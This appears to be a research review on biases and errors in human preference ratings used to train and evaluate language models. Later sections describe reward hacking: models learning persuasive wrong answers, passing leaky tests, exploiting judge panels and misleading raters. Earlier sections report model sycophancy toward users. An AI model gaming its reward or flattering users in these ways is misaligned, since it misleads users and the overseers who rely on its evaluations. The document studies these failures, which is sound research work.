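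In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. The second group may have missed errors that the first group marked, so this doesn't prove that they cared little about accuracy. But a developer who saw only the overall score would have learned little about factual errors or inconsistencies.

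Scoring each quality separately, as Coyne recommends, would only partly help. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. An answer to the wrong question can still be true, so a bad overall impression evidently affected the other judgments.

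### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for longer answers by calculating how often the longer answer won. In WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, it won 55.7% of the time. In a set of technical questions where votes on a public website determined the winner, it won 59.6% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 55.7% corresponds to an average lead in score of only about 0.23 for the longer answer.

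The reward model trained on WebGPT depended much more on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Part of that fall may be because balancing meant discarding data. Even so, the original reward model seems to have learned little besides length.

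Reinforcement learning with this reward model increased the average length of answers from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. This model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained in the standard way. The judges in these comparisons were LLMs imitating human raters, and they may favor length themselves, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked the two models equally.

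These were small models from 2023, and later work suggests that human raters' preference for length is not limited to WebGPT. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the scores that 1,396 people gave, on a 100-point scale, to 29,347 answers from 21 models in PRISM. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer, a typical difference within a conversation, scored 5.56 points higher. For comparison, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation was 52 points.

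Length was more strongly associated with scores than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured, including similarity to the prompt, their stand-in for relevance (3.69 points). Even together, the 12 features left most of the variation in scores unexplained. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, though only slightly. Before the conversations, they had rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Some may therefore have tried to reward accuracy but rewarded length instead.

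Although the analysis is recent, the ratings date from late 2023, when people were reacting to much weaker models. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words. A few extra sentences could easily improve an answer of that length but may add little to one of 800 words. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

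### Lists and headings

Chatbots often make their answers look organised with lists, headings and bold text. After controlling for length, Chen and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of this formatting in PRISM answers was associated with a score 1.93 points higher. The effect may be larger in other datasets. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing preference data, structured formatting is common in MultiPref and in general votes from arena-style sites, but much rarer in PRISM, which focuses on questions about values.

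*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. Answers with technical jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. These percentages could reflect the quality of the answers, since a model that writes tidy lists may also write better content.

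The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, structure, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness, one at a time. To exaggerate structure, for example, it turned a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same benefits. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair of answers.

Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' preference for lists closely matched people's. So people liked the lists even when the content was nearly the same. This was unusual among the five features. On average, people leaned slightly against answers with more of these features (a correlation of -0.12), while a strong reward model favored them (0.36). A reward model can therefore be more biased than the people it is meant to imitate, as Singhal and colleagues also found for length.

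The raters in this study may have been more careful than typical raters. For four of the five features, they earned a dollar for about four minutes' work on a single pair and had to justify their choice in writing. Raters who take a minute per pair might be swayed more by jargon or padding, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origins in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features.

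Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Raters also favored truthful answers, so their preference for agreement is a problem mainly when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they produced a truthful answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the persuasive answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access.

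The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Anthropic trained the reward model behind Claude 2 partly on human choices, and it scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model scored the false answer higher for 95% of all misconceptions. Developers who want models to correct users therefore have good reason to make the models explain their corrections.

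This experiment tested whether crowdworkers could see through a persuasive falsehood. It didn't test whether they liked being agreed with, because the misconception was supposedly someone else's. The 2022 data are more relevant to that weakness, since crowdworkers there held the conversations themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater.

This might help explain why the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues gave a milder result. Their raters read strangers' opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. People may well tolerate more flattery when it is directed at them, but neither study compared the two situations.

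Recent models still give in to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters are probably not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

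It is also unclear how often people notice sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found that it did not measure how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. A later study by Chi and colleagues did measure this, and found that lay raters often overlooked endorsement.

### When is a preference for length or style a bias?

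If users want more detail, a rater who picks the longer answer is doing the job properly. PRISM provides some evidence that users do want more detail. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave less weight to length in later ones. So the average preference for length partly reflects what these people wanted.

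Some public leaderboards now adjust statistically for style, but this can't fully separate style from quality. Chen and colleagues could control only for what they had measured, and a longer answer may contain a useful example that none of their 12 features captures. Removing the whole effect of length would then penalise the model for being helpful.

Rewriting an answer comes closer to isolating the feature, provided the content stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. But the content can still change. In their example of a wordier answer, the short version states that exercise reduces stress, while the long one adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol. A rater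 could reasonably prefer the long version for its extra information, or distrust it for the extra claims.

For matters of taste, an experiment like this is nearly enough. If people prefer a list to a paragraph with the same content, the list is better for them. For matters of fact, researchers also need gold labels to see whether the feature goes with correctness. Hosking and colleagues' own labels showed somewhat fewer factual errors in answers that used complex language than in those that used simple language (18.6% against 25.0%), but more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, so they weren't necessarily more useful.

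The clearest test would vary style and correctness separately. Researchers could take a right and a wrong answer to the same question, write each in a confident and a cautious style, and show each rater only one of the four versions. If raters accepted the wrong answer more often when it was written confidently, confidence would have raised the false positive rate. Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers but not their correctness. Sharma and colleagues varied correctness but made both answers convincing.

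### Do raters always have a preference to report?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't reflect any preference, not even one that is a poor guide to quality, such as a preference for length or flattery. They draw on research from the 1960s in which Converse asked people the same political questions months apart, and many gave essentially random answers. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and a rating form that requires a score encourages raters to do the same.

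A person with a constructed preference does have reasons, but puts them together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Similarly, a rater might value caution in one answer and find the same caution evasive an hour later.

Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and a consistent rater may give different scores to different answers. The 20% figure is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems.

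The researchers then looked only at 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case, a person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like inattention or confusion. In one of these, a person gave 47 and, on another occasion, 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.

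The sample is small, and the classification depends on Ghafouri and colleagues' interpretation. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible reason to rate such content differently. But PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt, so they might have rated a plain greeting higher when the other answers were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

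Other evidence suggests that PRISM participants did have some lasting preferences. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently across conversations in how much they weighed several features, especially length. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 of the original participants about 22 months later and showed them their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. Of these participants, 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and a person can have stable general wishes without a settled opinion about a particular answer.

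Ghafouri and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, again out of 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This comparison used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other prompts.

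Raters with above-median inconsistency also rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, which helps explain why removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may be an artifact of how consistency is measured, because someone who rates every alarming prompt at 100 will look very consistent. The more consistent raters were therefore not necessarily right about the prompts where the verdict changed.

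Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether raters' inconsistency might come mostly from inattention, be accounted for by better statistical models, or average out in large datasets. They reply that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that mistakes in a consistent direction won't average out. They concede that it isn't yet clear how common the problem is in real training data or how much it affects the resulting models.

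Working conditions could also sway raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress may change what raters reward, perhaps in the same way for many people doing the same job. This is plausible for contractors who also review disturbing content, but the paper proposes ways to test the idea without offering data of its own.

Asking raters to judge some items twice would be a fairly cheap way to find unstable ratings, though it would not detect a stable preference for confident prose. It is also unclear what developers should do with inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing them, or giving their ratings less weight, produces a better reward model.

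## When do rater errors cancel out, and when do they not?

A rater who gives the same polite greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next adds noise, while one who reliably prefers the more confident answer adds bias. Averaging over many ratings removes most of the noise but none of the bias. A simple model of a contest between two language models, A and B, shows why. It assumes every comparison has a correct winner, so it fits questions of correctness and quality better than questions of taste.

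### Random errors shrink a lead

Suppose A's answer is truly better on a share w of the prompts, and raters choose the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever model deserves to win. Raters then correctly choose A on w(1 - e) of the prompts and wrongly choose it on (1 - w)e of them, which adds up to:

Observed win rate = w(1 - e) + (1 - w)e = e + (1 - 2e)w

If model A is better on 60% of prompts and raters err 30% of the time, A's observed win rate is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54. The errors don't cancel completely, because A is better on most prompts and so loses more wins to mistakes than it gains from them. Its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to four, but it stays ahead as long as raters are right more than half the time. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true win rate, since (0.54 - 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.60.

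A smaller lead takes more ratings to detect. The 95% margin of error for a win rate near one half is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, or ten percentage points for 96 ratings and four for 600. If raters make random errors at rate e, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by about 1 / (1 - 2e)^2, which is 6.25 at an error rate of 0.30 and 25 at 0.40.

Cheap ratings are often better value by this arithmetic. An ordinary rater who errs at random 30% of the time gives more evidence per dollar than a specialist who never errs but costs ten times as much, provided both work at the same speed.

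Random errors can still change a ranking if raters find some models' answers harder to judge. Suppose a developer compares two new models with the same old one. Model C truly beats the old model on 70% of prompts, but its answers are technical and raters err 35% of the time, so its observed win rate is 56%. Model D truly wins on 65%, but raters err only 10% of the time, so its observed win rate is 62%. D looks better than C, although no rater was biased toward it.

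### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose A is truly better than B on only 45% of prompts but writes more confidently. Raters wrongly pick A on 40% of the prompts it should lose and wrongly reject it on 10% of those it should win. A's observed win rate is 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.625, so the worse model appears to win easily.

These raters are wrong on 26.5% of all comparisons, less than the 30% in the earlier example, where the right model won. A project's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right.

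Collecting more ratings makes the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. The margin of error falls from 9.5 points with 100 ratings to about one point with 10,000, and the developer can then report that A wins between 61% and 64% of the time.

The errors would cancel exactly if A gained as many undeserved wins as it lost deserved ones. Here it gains 22 undeserved wins per 100 comparisons and loses 4.5 deserved ones. Checking this balance requires gold labels. Several of the errors already described are lopsided. For instance, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and the less consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm data tended to give lower scores.

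Raters' preference for confident prose does little harm to a comparison between two models that write with equal confidence, because neither gains an advantage. If one writes more confidently, the preference skews the comparison in its favor.

### Majority votes

A common remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and almost infallible when the group is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews this result and the many that followed it.

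With three raters, the majority is wrong if at least two of them are. If each rater is wrong with probability e, the probability of this is 3e^2(1 - e) + e^3. For an error rate of 0.30, this gives 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, and with eleven raters the probability falls to 0.078. But if each rater's error rate is 0.70, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.784, and adding raters increases that probability.

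Few raters are wrong 70% of the time overall, but they may well be on some prompts. Suppose raters have an error rate of 0.20 on the 80% of prompts that are straightforward, and 0.70 on the 20% that contain a persuasive mistake. The average error rate is still 0.30. A majority vote of three raters lowers it only to 0.24, and even a thousand raters would leave it at about 0.20, because the majority would be right on nearly all the straightforward prompts and wrong on nearly all the others.

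Condorcet's result also requires independent judgments, and putting raters in separate rooms doesn't guarantee them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never influence each other may still make the same mistake because of a common cause, such as misleading evidence. The answer being rated is one such cause, since everyone who reads a fluent paragraph with an invented statistic has the same reason to believe the statistic.

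### High agreement, low accuracy

InstructGPT's main group of raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two raters who are each right with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers, this happens with probability q^2 + (1 - q)^2. An agreement rate of 73% then implies that they are right 84% of the time. (It also fits raters who are right 16% of the time, since people who are usually wrong agree just as often.)

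The same agreement rate can occur with much lower accuracy when raters share errors than when their errors are independent. Suppose all raters make the same mistake on 30% of prompts, and each is independently right 74% of the time on the rest. Two raters would then agree on 73% of prompts, but each would be right on only 52%.

Annotators can agree because they make the same mistake, a problem Passonneau and Carpenter describe as "two wrongs make a right" in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). When one of them helped build a collection of texts with the names marked, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

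Good raters can also have a low agreement score, so a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of only about 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter give a case in which kappa is slightly negative.

Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, described earlier, gives some idea of how often real raters share errors. One rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the raters' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, the majority should have agreed 81% of the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and allowing for their mistakes lowers the expected figure to about 78%. This is close to the observed 77%, so the raters' errors in that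 project may have been largely independent.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, raters' errors were correlated. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the gold labels, so if their errors had been independent, the correlation between two raters should have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. It was 0.63. The raters were evidently responding to something in common besides whether the program passed all its tests. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since a program that fails one test is better than one that fails them all, but a majority vote among these raters would remove far fewer errors than Condorcet's theorem implies.

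Shared errors can also corrupt the test of a model trained on the labels. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added human mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They scored it on the other 1,000 against both the faulty and the correct labels. When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels because it had ignored much of the noise.

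In a simulation, when a coder overused one label, a network trained on its labels learned to overuse it too. If the mistakes were frequent enough, the network's score against the faulty labels was too high. When the items' features were only weakly related to their correct labels, the score could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8, a level computational linguists often took as a guarantee of good data.

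Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and checking whether their labels are related. This can expose one rater's habit of overusing a label, but not a mistake that both always make, because that mistake produces no disagreement.

### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had in mind patient records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient.

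The method starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label when the provisional label is, say, "correct" or "incorrect". The next round gives more weight to raters who usually match the provisional labels. This improves the labels, which in turn improves the estimates of the raters. The calculation repeats until the estimates barely change.

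Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with three raters and a word that has two meanings. Meaning 1 accounts for 20% of its uses and meaning 2 for 80%.

| Rater | Chooses 1 when 1 is right | Chooses 1 when 2 is right | Choice for this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

The method multiplies how common each meaning is by the probability that the three raters would make these choices if that meaning were correct. For meaning 1, this is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.010. For meaning 2, it is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.077. Meaning 2 therefore has a probability of 89%. Two of the three raters chose meaning 1, but it is the less common meaning, and those two raters often choose it by mistake.

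The same calculation gives no weight to someone who clicks at random, but it can use a biased rater's labels. If a rater accepts nearly everything, a rejection from that person is strong evidence of a problem. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on crowdworkers' labels for 45 words, with up to 25 labels per sentence, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. It produced a label with high estimated certainty for most sentences, even for words on which the trained annotators had low agreement.

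That certainty depends on what *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the method's key assumption. Among items with the same correct label, one rater's choice must not help predict another's. Suppose four crowdworkers and a pharmacist judge answers about drug doses, and the crowdworkers all tend to accept fluent answers. The method uses only the labels, in which the crowdworkers agree with one another and the pharmacist keeps disagreeing, so it may well rate the pharmacist as the least reliable of the five.

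Newer methods try to relax this assumption. *CARE* (2026) combines the scores of several LLM judges and accounts for hidden factors, such as length or formality, that may sway all of them at once. This could in principle work for people too. But ratings alone can show only that raters are responding to something in common. Deciding whether that is quality or length takes outside knowledge, such as a few gold labels.

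### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested how much a developer's choice of raters matters. It used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so any rule for settling their disagreements would strongly affect the results. Jha therefore concentrated on 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

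The experts and the crowd gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either group's labels. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and the ranking of six models was again the same with either group's labels.

The 9.2% represents about 265 comparisons, only 2.5% of the full dataset. Reversals rose to 29.8% of the full dataset under a rule that gave the win to the first answer whenever either member of a pair had chosen it.

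Two pairs of equally good raters would also sometimes pick opposite winners by chance. If every rater were independently right 84% of the time, this would happen in about 7% of the cases where the raters within each pair agreed. Much of the 9.2% could therefore be noise, so it isn't good evidence that experts and crowdworkers value different things.

Jha also warns against being reassured by the stable ranking. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points. Two models swap places only if the gap between them shrinks by more than its own size, and one of the six was 11.1 points from its nearest rival, too far for shifts of this size to change its rank. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and, by Jha's estimate, had a 38% chance of swapping, but happened not to.

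Win rates are closer together on leaderboards with more models. Jha estimated the chance that switching raters would displace at least one model, assuming the models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates. The chance was 0.28 for six models, 0.86 for ten and over 0.99 for twenty.

These estimates are one researcher's extrapolations from data on six models, and they assume that shifts in win rate are independent and normally distributed. As a check, Jha resampled the real comparisons and found a displacement in 28% of the resamples, the same as the estimate for six models. But that estimate assumes the models are evenly spaced, which the real ones weren't. Putting their actual gaps into the same formula gives a chance of about 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence, and the formula may overstate the risk for larger leaderboards too. We can still expect more swaps when more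 models are packed closely together, though a swap between two models a point apart may not matter much to anyone choosing between them.

Individual labels can also be unreliable even when the ranking is stable. Reversals can balance out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns from each label, and researchers often test LLM judges on individual labels too. Jha tested three LLM judges. On comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first, the judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Across all comparisons, the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero.

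Whether an LLM judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the researchers hired. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to validate LLM judges, acknowledges that a judge can score well by repeating human errors, and that this limits every test that uses human labels as the reference. Adding more judges may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that several judges may make the same mistake, so their consensus can contain much less information than a consensus of the same number of independent judges.

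### More prompts or more raters?

A developer who can afford a fixed number of ratings can spread them over many prompts or collect several for each. More prompts are usually better for measuring a win rate. With a true win rate of 60% and a random error rate of 30%, one rating on each of 600 prompts gives an expected lead of 4.0 points over 50%, with a margin of error of 4.0 points. Using the same 600 ratings to get the majority verdict of three raters on each of 200 prompts raises the expected lead to 5.7 points, because the majority makes fewer mistakes, but the margin of error grows to 6.9 points.

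*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings. Rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. This supports the decision by Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, to collect mostly one label per comparison.

Other research seems to recommend the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison between models more reproducible on the same budget. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of related work at Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal, or 20 people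 could all try the same 50 meals.

The advice depends on what the developer wants to measure. In *Forest vs Tree*, the study behind that summary, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from datasets with several labels per item. They used it to compare a model whose labels followed the same pattern as people's with one whose labels had some added noise, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart. The table shows results for two measures, one based on the most common label and the other on how closely a model matched the full spread of opinion.

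| What raters judged | Most common label | Full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Having many raters per item helps show how opinion divides, which one person's answer can't do. A few were enough to identify the most common label in these three datasets, although a task with twelve possible labels needed 100.

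At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. Eight prompts couldn't represent what people ask a chatbot, however many raters judged each one. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their results on newly collected data.

Real projects may also need larger budgets because each person rates many items. A rater who is quick to call things toxic will do so again and again, so 20 ratings from that person contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took this into account for the toxicity data, in which the same raters had labeled batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed for the most common label rose from 500 to 2,500. (The 500 is lower than the figure in the table because the researchers used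 a different simulation.)

None of these studies offers a way to correct for mistakes that raters share. The simulations treat people's labels as the standard, so a model that makes the same mistakes counts as a good one. In the example where the worse model wins 62.5% of the time, one rating per prompt would lead to the wrong conclusion, and collecting a hundred per prompt would increase confidence in it.

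### Could strain bias many raters at once?

Stress may be another cause of error that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect raters under sustained strain to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall win rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the shift, even if the raters have no contact with one another and their other errors are independent.

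Shared conditions could also make the results less precise. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material, may tend to make the same choices, so each extra rater adds less information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (n - 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so a thousand raters who each judge one pair would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on a win rate near one half would be 14 percentage points instead of 3.

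Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who compare chatbot answers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and it isn't clear how many raters work under similar conditions. The design effect is a useful warning even if strain doesn't matter, because raters who follow the same ambiguous instructions could also make correlated mistakes.

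If the hypothesis is right, raters will increasingly favor answers that validate the user as they see more distressing content. The hypothesis would look weaker if their choices stayed stable within a session and over months, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. Outsiders can't easily check this because public datasets rarely record what raters saw beforehand, but a developer that keeps rater IDs, timestamps and task histories could look for this drift in its existing ratings.

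## Can training on flawed ratings make a model look better without being better?

The calculations about win rates held the models' answers fixed, but training changes them. If raters occasionally mistake a certain kind of bad answer for a good one, the model can learn to give that kind of answer regularly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

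### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a model answers the same hard question many times. Half of its answers are right, 45% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but persuasive, perhaps because they cite an invented statistic. Raters accept 80% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasive wrong ones. Each kind of answer earns a reward equal to its acceptance rate.

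In theory, the best trade-off between a higher reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting version gives each kind of answer a new share of the output that is proportional to:

old share × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further from where it started.

| | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Approval rate | False positive rate |
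|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 53.5% | 27.0% |
| β = 0.10 | 78.5% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| β = 0.05 | 57.5% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| β = 0.02 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 89.4% | 90.0% |

With the strongest penalty, training makes the model much better, although nearly all of its remaining mistakes are persuasive. As the penalty weakens, approval keeps rising while accuracy falls, until persuasive mistakes replace almost all the right answers. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see steady progress.

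This happens because the raters in the example slightly prefer persuasive mistakes to right answers. If they accepted only 75% of the persuasive mistakes, the model would be right 96% of the time with β at 0.05. So training can work even when raters miss many errors, as long as right answers score highest. It fails when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because then something else, such as a confident tone, determines which answer scores highest.

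Two experiments from 2026 show parts of this pattern with automatic checks instead of raters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. It ran the training twice, changing only the tests, so that one version let more faulty programs through. The leakier tests gave 8.37 points more reward, with no measured change in the models' performance on separate, stricter tests. For one family of models, the researchers examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward despite failing the stricter tests and found that about half were actually wrong.

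The model had already produced the same wrong programs before training. This fits the example above, in which training only makes existing mistakes more common.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models judged solutions to school-level maths problems. At first, training against the panel's verdicts made the solver more accurate. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the panel's reward kept rising. The solver had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted, so adding judges did not protect against a weakness they shared.

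### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can mislead real people by training small language models on two tasks with gold labels. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone. In the reading task, based on QuALITY, they reduced each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises.

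They used three different rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments in an earlier study with no time limit. Another was trained on about 39,000 general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how raters judged programs. The raters mostly tried a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters.

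Wen and colleagues chose capable raters to judge the results. For reading, they hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept the 35 who did well enough on ten practice items. For programming, they started with 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten after removing those who were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT.

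The raters also had a financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so a rater who took three minutes per question and was always right would have made $60 an hour. In programming, they earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct and $1 for one that was wrong.

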